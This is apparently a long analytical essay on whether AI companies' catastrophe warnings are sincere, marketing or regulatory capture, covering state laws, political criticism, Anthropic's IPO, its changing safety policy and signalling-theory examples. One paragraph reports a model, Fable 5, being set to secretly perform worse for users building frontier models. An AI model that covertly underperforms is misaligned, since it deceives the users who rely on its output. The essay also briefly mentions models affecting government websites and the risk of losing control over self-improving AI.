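The California law, SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its main duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on the risks of models they use internally. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

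A startup that builds a legal assistant on top of Claude has no duties under the law, because it has not trained a frontier model. A startup with $50 million in revenue that does train one must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious accidents. Amodei's statement that the law applies only to the very largest companies is therefore slightly too strong, but the duties are a light burden for anyone who can afford such a training run.

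Anthropic's annualised revenue was $7 billion when Amodei made his statement, 14 times the threshold, and by August 2026 it had grown to 130 times the threshold.

Companies with revenue just above the $500 million threshold have the most reason to complain. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take about 0.8% of revenue at a company with $600 million, and less than 0.01% at one with $65 billion. Safety paperwork therefore favours giants, but few companies are rich enough to train a frontier model and still that close to the threshold.

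New York's RAISE Act shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The legislature's original bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final version uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue, as California's law does. The original bill could have covered a young company with large investments but no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded. The final version exempts such a company from the main duties until its revenue passes the threshold. A company that wanted to burden its newest rivals would have preferred the spending threshold.

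Neither law forbids companies from publishing open-weight models, and small developers get the same exemption whether or not their models are open-weight. Judging by these laws, Sacks's accusation was weak when he made it.

The criticism better fits the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026. Waiting several months for approval would hurt a startup with one model more than a company with ten. The tests could also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic can watch how people use Claude and cut off an abuser, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. An open-weight model might therefore fail a fair test of the danger that an equally capable closed model would pass. The rule would protect Anthropic's business even if the people who wrote it cared only about safety.

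Sacks repeated his charge in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange that followed. Amodei replied to Baker in a post, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that he wanted to leave room for open-weight models. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with long queues, and predicted that models would have to wait in line for approval. Kahn concedes that big companies usually find it easier to comply with regulation, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, though it regulates them.

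Karpf also fears regulatory capture, but he thinks the regulation Anthropic wants is too gentle, whereas Sacks thinks it is too much. He objects that Amodei would have the government require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because he expects someone who sits beside Anthropic's engineers on a fifth of their pay to eventually apply for a job there. He prefers the approach of Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants the agency to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. When Amodei published his November proposals, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise described him as asking the government to impose his own rules on the whole industry.

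### What each charge predicts

A sincere company may also launch products and lobby for laws, so neither is strong evidence of its motives. If the warnings are marketing, the company is likely to exaggerate what its models can do and to stop giving the warnings once they start to frighten buyers. If the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, it is likely to favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself, even when another rule would make people just as safe.

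The evidence that the warnings are marketing is mixed. Outside tests of Mythos mostly supported Anthropic's claims. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day, but the company updates its products so often that an essay published on almost any date would appear close to an update. Altman's behaviour fits the marketing explanation better. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from September 2024, when OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, he did not mention extinction and named disruption to jobs as the main specific drawback. He may have honestly changed his mind, but he would have written much the same essay if his aim had been to sell AI.

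Amodei kept speaking out after investors complained. Kahn reports that in August Baker blamed him for turning the public against AI and so increasing opposition to new data centers. If Baker is right, the warnings are bad for business, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are advertising. They could still impress a bank's security department while alarming people who live next to a data center. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's distrust of AI companies, and said people distrust them because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

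OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill, in 2024, a year after Altman and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction. A company that warns of disaster and then fights the rules is not pursuing regulatory capture, though its warnings may still be marketing. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

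The best evidence that Anthropic uses safety against its rivals comes from a restriction on Fable 5, not from legislation. When it released the model, Anthropic announced that it would secretly perform worse for anyone using it to develop frontier language models. Thompson quotes the company as saying it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but the measure hinders Anthropic's competitors whatever the reason for it. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of use. After protests, the company dropped the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to a weaker model.

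Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders really believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and he does not conclude that the reason was a pretext. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the policies that follow from their belief are so good for business. He finds their sincerity more worrying than cynicism, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

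## The view that the warnings are alarmist and harm the country

Some politicians and executives call the warnings alarmist. They think the warnings frighten people, discourage them from investing in AI or using it, and help China catch up with the United States. Some of them also suspect the companies' motives, but their argument doesn't depend on that suspicion, because even a sincere warning can do damage.

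### The case for less alarm

Unlike a flood warning, which lets people carry their furniture upstairs, a warning that AI may kill everyone within ten years gives them nothing comparable to do, and they may simply come to fear the technology. That fear does harm even if the danger is real. A hospital that avoids AI may miss diagnoses, and a company that avoids it may be easier to hack, since criminals will use AI whether or not their targets do.

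Fear can also lead to bad laws. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House advisers now see the heads of AI companies as a political liability. She argues that the executives' talk of global catastrophe is turning an already complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic". Lawmakers complained to her that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. She says even officials who favour AI wish the companies' founders would stop talking and build their products safely.

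Someone who wants strict safety rules could agree with much of this view. Amodei himself criticised "doomerism" in January, though his critics think he is now engaging in it.

Some people who are tired of AI executives don't think the executives exaggerate the danger. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi that billionaires can't be trusted to keep the public safe, which is an argument for more regulation. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) describes Republicans who trust the technology but distrust the largest companies that make it.

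### Senator Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, made the complaint directly to Amodei in a letter of 5 October 2026, quoted in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and said he could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in it while telling them that what it sells might "ultimately lead to their extinction".

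Moreno supported this with statements from Anthropic's current and former staff, including Coxon's charge that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. He also quoted Amodei, who had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed, and had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Moreno concluded that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the name President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.

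Some of these statements support Moreno more than others. Coxon no longer spoke for Anthropic. Amodei's 25% doesn't necessarily mean extinction, because AI could go very badly and still leave most people alive. His remark on CNN is the best evidence for Moreno, because the chief executive was largely agreeing with a man who had accused the company of recklessness.

Moreno also wrote in the letter that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That implies annual revenue of just under $48 billion, roughly four times the $11.5 billion reported for the second quarter in Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). People who buy at that price can lose a lot if growth disappoints, but the valuation also suggests that months of warnings had not deterred investors.

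李 reported in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, for a Chinese financial news site, that Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and defend against attacks that use AI. Moreno added that dealing with the risks did not require pausing or giving up America's lead. Amodei could accept most of that. He published a long essay on AI's benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start. He also says pacing does not mean stopping. The two still disagree about how fast to go and how much to say about the worst outcomes.

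Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, perhaps partly because it was in its quiet period, the time around an IPO when securities law restricts what a company may say. Amodei had already responded in August to critics who blamed his messaging for the backlash against AI. Semafor reports that he thought the most effective reply would be "actually curing cancer" and other diseases, and that he endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

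### The race with China

Officials in the Trump administration made a version of the argument about China well before Moreno wrote. On this view, frightening talk leads to rules and delays that slow American companies while Chinese companies catch up. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. David Sacks helped write the administration's AI plan that July, titled *Winning the Race*, and attacked Anthropic for fear-mongering three months later. Trump has rejected a slowdown for much the same reason.

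Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts more emphasis on the public mood. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, a prediction he soon softened, and complained of cynicism and excessive regulation in the West. On a podcast in January 2026 he argued that stories about the end of the world scare people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. If he is right, a country could fall behind because its people fear AI, even if it passes no laws against it.

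Huang became blunter after Amodei's September essay. In the interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific. He put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at 0%. He would rather apply existing laws than write new ones for AI, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also suspects the people who issue the warnings of hidden motives.

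Huang has a large financial interest in the matter, because AI companies would buy Nvidia's chips more slowly if they slowed down. His estimate is also hard to defend as a literal zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks earlier Huang had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a company could lose control of a model without ending the world. But anyone who takes loss of control seriously would need a good reason to rule out the end of the world completely.

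Huang is an awkward ally for people who worry about China, because he objects to stoking that worry. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) reports that in July he criticised AI leaders for frightening Washington about China's progress and Americans about unemployment. Fear of China strengthens the case for export controls, which keep Nvidia from selling its best chips there. Amodei supports those controls, and Anthropic does no business with Chinese state-linked firms, according to The Decoder. Taken as a whole, the policies Amodei advocates would therefore slow Chinese developers too.

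The warnings can help China only if they slow American companies down, and so far they have done little of that. The Trump administration dropped a draft plan for mandatory testing in favour of a voluntary scheme, as 李 recounts. The delay Anthropic announced in November was six weeks. But if American companies alone paused for a year, they could well lose their lead.

The argument also assumes that whoever wins the race can control what they have built. If Amodei is right about the danger, an American company that wins with a model it can't control has gained nothing, but if he is wrong, a slowdown gives up some of the lead for no benefit. People who agree on how serious the Chinese threat is can therefore disagree about slowing down because they differ on how dangerous the technology is.

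### Is it inconsistent to sell the shares?

Moreno's question about savings has an answer, because extinction would wipe out every investment equally. Suppose an investor believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives, the investor expects $100 of Anthropic shares to become $200 and $100 in a fund that tracks the whole market to become $150. Allowing for the chance of extinction, the shares are worth $180 on average and the fund $135. If that chance is 25%, they are worth $150 and $112.50. The shares are worth a third more than the fund in both cases. A frightened investor might save less and spend more, but would have no financial reason to prefer a different share.

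Smaller disasters are worse for shareholders, because Anthropic could collapse while the rest of the economy carries on. An AI system might cause a few billion dollars of damage and lead to lawsuits, a ban or lost customers. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor should want to pay less for shares that carry this risk.

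Many publicly traded companies admit that their products are dangerous. Cigarette makers, for example, say that smoking causes fatal diseases. But smokers mostly choose the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also harm people who never used the product.

Nuclear power is a better comparison, since an accident could harm people who live for miles around. Private insurers would not cover the largest possible accident at an American reactor, so in 1957 Congress limited the operators' liability and promised government money beyond what the insurers would pay. Nobody accuses the owners of contradicting themselves when they sell shares, partly because the government licenses reactors and decides whether they are safe enough to run. The comparison has limits, since no nuclear company tells its investors that its reactors might end humanity. But it suggests that the remedy for a dangerous product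 is outside control, which Amodei is asking for, rather than more optimistic statements from the chief executive.

Moreno's objection also has a moral version, which the arithmetic does not refute. Buyers in an IPO give the company money to build more powerful models, so they help to create the danger. Anthropic replies that the money goes to a developer that will make AI safer than its rivals would. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observes that the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The founders tell prospective shareholders that they started Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

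That makes the sale consistent if Anthropic reduces the danger, but the company is not certain that it will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes its admission that the capabilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Moreno asked his question on behalf of Americans as investors, but Americans who will never own a share have a stronger grievance, because investors can decline the offer and at least get part of the profits in return for the risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus, written for the public.

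### Would silence be better?

Six days before Moreno sent his letter, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company had warned investors about the risk of human extinction. Disclosure is compulsory in a prospectus, so Anthropic could not have left the warning out to satisfy him.

The law does not oblige Amodei to say the same on CNN, so Moreno could fairly ask him to leave the subject to the lawyers. But then people who watch television would not learn of a danger described in the prospectus. If Amodei offered reassurance he did not believe, he could also mislead investors. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. When a company says less about a risk, the risk stays the same and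 investors pay too much for the shares.

Officials in Washington still want to hear about safety incidents. Curi reports that they were angry with Amodei for attending a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told the government on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies concerned once it had finished its reviews. The officials' position is more reasonable than a demand that Amodei shut up. They want fewer predictions of doom, which they can't act on, and prompt, specific reports of actual incidents.

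### Have the warnings scared off money or customers?

Amodei's warnings do not seem to have put off customers of Anthropic, which should be among the first companies to suffer if they did. Semafor reports that its revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026, and that it was aiming for as much as $200 billion a year by 2028. Investors who had read about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" then bought its shares in the largest IPO on record.

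This is good evidence that demand did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the warnings did no harm. AI companies have been short of computing power, as Thompson noted, and a company that can't serve all its customers may lose some without selling less. Anthropic's reputation for caution might also attract buyers while its warnings drive people away from AI in general. In that case other companies would lose the sales, and the losses would not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

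Any damage from the warnings is more likely to appear in local politics than in sales, because people who fear AI can try to stop a data center even if they would never have bought anything from Anthropic. Curi cites a poll in which most Americans considered AI bad for society. But people also object to data centers because of noise, water use and electricity bills, and they worry about their jobs. Blaming Amodei for their opposition would require showing that they would have welcomed the data center if he had kept quiet.

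## The view that the companies do not act on their own warnings

Many AI safety campaigners think the danger is real and accuse the companies of racing towards it. While Senator Moreno wants Amodei to sound less alarmed, these campaigners want Anthropic to act on its warnings. Anthropic gets more of this criticism than its rivals because it has built its reputation on caution.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

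The Center for AI Safety organised a statement against Anthropic that went online on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's statement on extinction in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company has itself warned that people might lose control of such AI and that power might end up in too few hands. The statement also says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

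*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. They include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three Fields Medal winners, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal. The leaders of several campaigns to pause AI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all fear a company that has come to believe the world is better off if it dominates.

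The statement made it easier for them to agree by attributing the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so people can sign without believing the warning. Marcus signed, though two months earlier he had argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that constant talk of the end of the world was making AI's real harms worse. He can consistently think that a company that does believe in the danger shouldn't be racing towards it.

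Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf is chief scientist of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and could lose business under strict safety rules. The list is good evidence that very different people distrust Anthropic, but each charge needs its own evidence.

Anthropic's own publications support much of the charge about self-improving AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves" and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. So Anthropic is speeding up a process that it considers dangerous. The claim that it is racing to finish that process first is more open to interpretation,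 since Anthropic says full self-improvement is not inevitable and Amodei has since asked for a legal limit on it. According to Constantin, the center also complains that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. That fits poorly with asking for a limit, though a company whose AI does much of its work would have to tell investors so.

Anthropic advertises its caution. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hours before trading began, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, spoke at the Nasdaq exchange about the "safety-first" culture that sets Anthropic apart. The signatories think this advertising misleads people. They may be right, but that depends on how safe the company is, which the two sides dispute.

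The signatories accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation that serves its own interests. This accusation is weak when applied to the state laws Anthropic has supported, because those laws exempt smaller companies from their main duties. The center says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did so with at least one, California's SB 1047, though it spoke fairly well of the bill after its sponsor amended it.

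On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic talks about safety more than any other AI company, but some safety researchers think it has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI, and if they are right, its good intentions make little difference.

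### Jacob Coxon's reasons for leaving

Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, spoke at the protest. He wrote that staff at OpenAI, another former employer, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else would act responsibly.

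When Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", he was judging their strategy, not reporting misconduct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He thought the work was inadequate to withstand the pressure of competition. In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that it might, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

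Coxon gave up some money to say so. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain from a scandal at Anthropic, but he had attacked OpenAI just as harshly. Opponents emphasized his short stay, and some also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, but neither fact bears much on whether he was right. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) considers the timing of the interview normal for anyone who leaves with a message.

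Hubinger's reply is better known for his estimate of the chance of extinction, but in it he also admitted that Anthropic, though trying its best, does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees worry more, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These admissions damage Anthropic more than Coxon's posts because they come from people who lead its safety research and have chosen to stay.

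Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but paddo observes that they agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought it might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a private company should not make such momentous decisions alone. Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. paddo writes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little unfair, since Amodei had promised the day before to let outside evaluators into the company. However, the promise didn't commit Anthropic to build more slowly.

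### Who should set the pace?

Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, doubts that any company should make this decision. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that laws can change what makes money but good intentions usually cannot. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf therefore expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

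The share sale is a poor test of how worried Amodei is, because he could believe the money would help a careful company stay ahead of careless ones. Altman did put off OpenAI's share sale and cited safety, yet Karpf trusts him less than he trusts Amodei.

Karpf has a better argument about embedded evaluators. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects embedded evaluators to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check on Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

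Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei agrees that governments should require evaluators. They still disagree about who should design the rules. Amodei thinks the companies' technical knowledge is useful for this, whereas Karpf thinks their interests will distort whatever they propose. Anthropic's record can help test Karpf's prediction that the company will abandon commitments once they become inconvenient, but it can't settle who should design the rules.

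### Promises and deeds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the unilateral promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and risk reports that outsiders sometimes review.

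| Company | Promise or position | Later conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023: Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | May 2025: he tells the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous | Reversed |
| OpenAI | July 2023: the company promises a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence | May 2024: it disbands the team responsible | Broken |
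| Anthropic | September 2023: it promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | February 2026: it removes the promise | Dropped |
| Anthropic | It bars the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans | February 2026: it refuses the Pentagon's demand to lift the limits | Kept |
| Anthropic | February 2026: it sets a goal of better tests of its safeguards by January 2027 | October 2026: it reports that it has met the goal | Kept |

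The record supports the signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change. Anthropic (2026) announced and explained the new version in a blog post, and the news media covered it. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and justify important changes to their safety plans. "Quietly" describes the later revisions a little better. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, two of the gravest dangers the policy covers. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that anyone can read, but few people outside the field are likely to follow five versions in five months.

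Anthropic kept a costly promise in the same week that it dropped this one. Bacon reports in *The week when AI changed everything* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", and threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and bar military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. A company that cared only about money would probably have given in, but Amodei refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

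The other promise Anthropic kept was easier. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an automated system that finds ways around Claude's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic says it succeeded on 6 October, almost three months early. But it set the goal and graded the result itself. The goal also never required it to slow down, whereas the promise it dropped could have stopped it from training its next model.

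OpenAI has changed its mind about regulation more than once. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for a federal agency that could grant and revoke developers' licences. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. A preference for one national law could explain both decisions, but not why Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that government approval would be disastrous, since he had proposed federal licensing himself. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was again in favour of binding rules that would slow every company down.

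OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on learning to control superintelligence. People familiar with the work later told *Fortune* that the team doing this research never received that share. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August 2026 it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Two weeks later, Altman said the company could not push much further on capabilities until it understood its models better. He may have meant that this model would be the last for a while. But he has also said OpenAI should not train a model without a credible safety case, so it is fair to ask what the safety case for this one was.

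### The companies' replies

Anthropic's defenders argue that it never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. Anthropic benefited from that impression, since many people trusted it because of a promise that was weaker than it sounded.

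The main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone lets rivals take the lead, and they may be less careful. That may well be true, but it was also true in 2023. A promise to pause is only worth making if the company will keep it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic could answer that in 2023 it hoped its rivals and governments would follow. Several competitors did publish similar policies, and GovAI says these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But those laws don't require any company to pause when a rival won't.

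Companies also say that safety policies have to change as they learn more. This is a good reason to drop a test that turned out to measure nothing useful or a safeguard that did not work, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. Amodei had written less than a month earlier that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, so any change in the evidence had made a pause more likely to be needed.

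Critics find these replies too convenient because such replies could excuse almost any decision to continue developing AI. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company has not changed its aims and still puts "safety and humans at the center". In September, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quoted Anthropic's recent commitment to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

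Since then Anthropic has accepted some limits on its own speed, including the delay to its next training run. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying this itself, but with a wait of 14 days. A company that fears losing its lead might reasonably accept a short wait alone and a longer one if its rivals had to wait too. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei thinks the danger calls for.

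## What an IPO and a company's record do to a warning's credibility

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe what its leaders believe, so people judge its warnings by what the company says and does. Economists, who have studied this problem for decades, advise listeners to ask what the speaker would have said if the opposite were true.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it. In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The closer their interests are, the more the expert can credibly convey.

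Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the government at first considers every number equally likely. The government wants a response that matches the danger. The company wants one that is ten points stronger, perhaps because strict rules would burden its rivals. The government can't believe a claim that the danger is 62, since a company that knew it was 52 would say the same. The most the company can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30. The government then chooses the middle of that range, responding at 65 if the danger is above 30 and at 15 if it is below. When the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a response of 40, which is halfway between the two. It therefore prefers the stronger response when the danger is above 30 and the weaker one when it is below, so it has no reason to lie. But if the company wanted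 a response 25 or more points too strong, the government would learn nothing from its warnings.

With real AI companies, listeners don't know whether a warning overstates or understates the danger. A company that wants to impress buyers would exaggerate it, while one that wants to avoid regulation would play it down, as Coxon says executives do with the press.

A costly signal is an act that is believable because an insincere person would have to give up too much to do it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses the example of a university degree. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if less able people find a degree much harder to get, employers can infer ability from it even if the university taught nothing useful. They couldn't do so if the degree were equally hard for everyone. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares,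 which was a costly signal because someone only pretending to worry would probably have waited.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should change someone's mind. In this example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. The company warns 90% of the time if the danger is real. It still warns 60% of the time if there is no danger, because it loses nothing by warning and gains good publicity.

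In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 200, and the company warns in 180 of them. In the other 800 the danger is not real, but the company still warns in 480. So the reader hears 660 warnings, of which 180 are right. A confident public warning from the people who know most should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20% to only 27%.

If insincere warnings hurt the company enough that it warns only 15% of the time when the danger is not real, it gives 120 false warnings instead of 480. The reader then hears 300 warnings, of which 180 are right, so the reader's belief that a given warning is true rises to 60%.

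| How often the company warns if the danger is not real | Belief after a warning | Belief if the company says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 15% | 60% | 3% |

People who start with different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they all reason correctly. After the more believable warning, someone who starts at 2% reaches only 11%, while someone who starts at 50% reaches 86%.

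A company that issues a false warning may be honestly mistaken rather than lying. Making warnings expensive deters liars but does little to deter companies that are sincerely wrong, so it can't eliminate false warnings.

An IPO can make a company's warning more or less credible, depending on how the company expected the warning to affect its share price. If it expected to frighten buyers, it was risking a lower price, and an insincere company would have kept quiet until it had the money. Anthropic initially sold 980 million shares, so each dollar off the price would have cost it $980 million. But an insincere company would have good reason to give warnings if it expected them to raise the price by persuading buyers that its product was extraordinarily powerful. The company's expectation matters even if the warning turned out to have a different effect.

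A very high cost can also keep honest companies from warning. If it cut the chance that a company warns of a real danger from 90% to 50%, while the chance of a false warning stayed at 15%, a warning would raise belief in the danger to 45% instead of 60%.

### False alarms and broken promises

If a reader has seen a company's earlier warnings come to nothing, they should assume that the company is more likely to warn without good reason. In the example, when the rate of false warnings rises from 15% to 30%, the reader's belief after a warning that the danger is real falls from 60% to 43%.

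The best research on false alarms is about weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, across areas of the United States, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths from a tornado. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their guesses about how often warnings were false had little relation to the actual rate.

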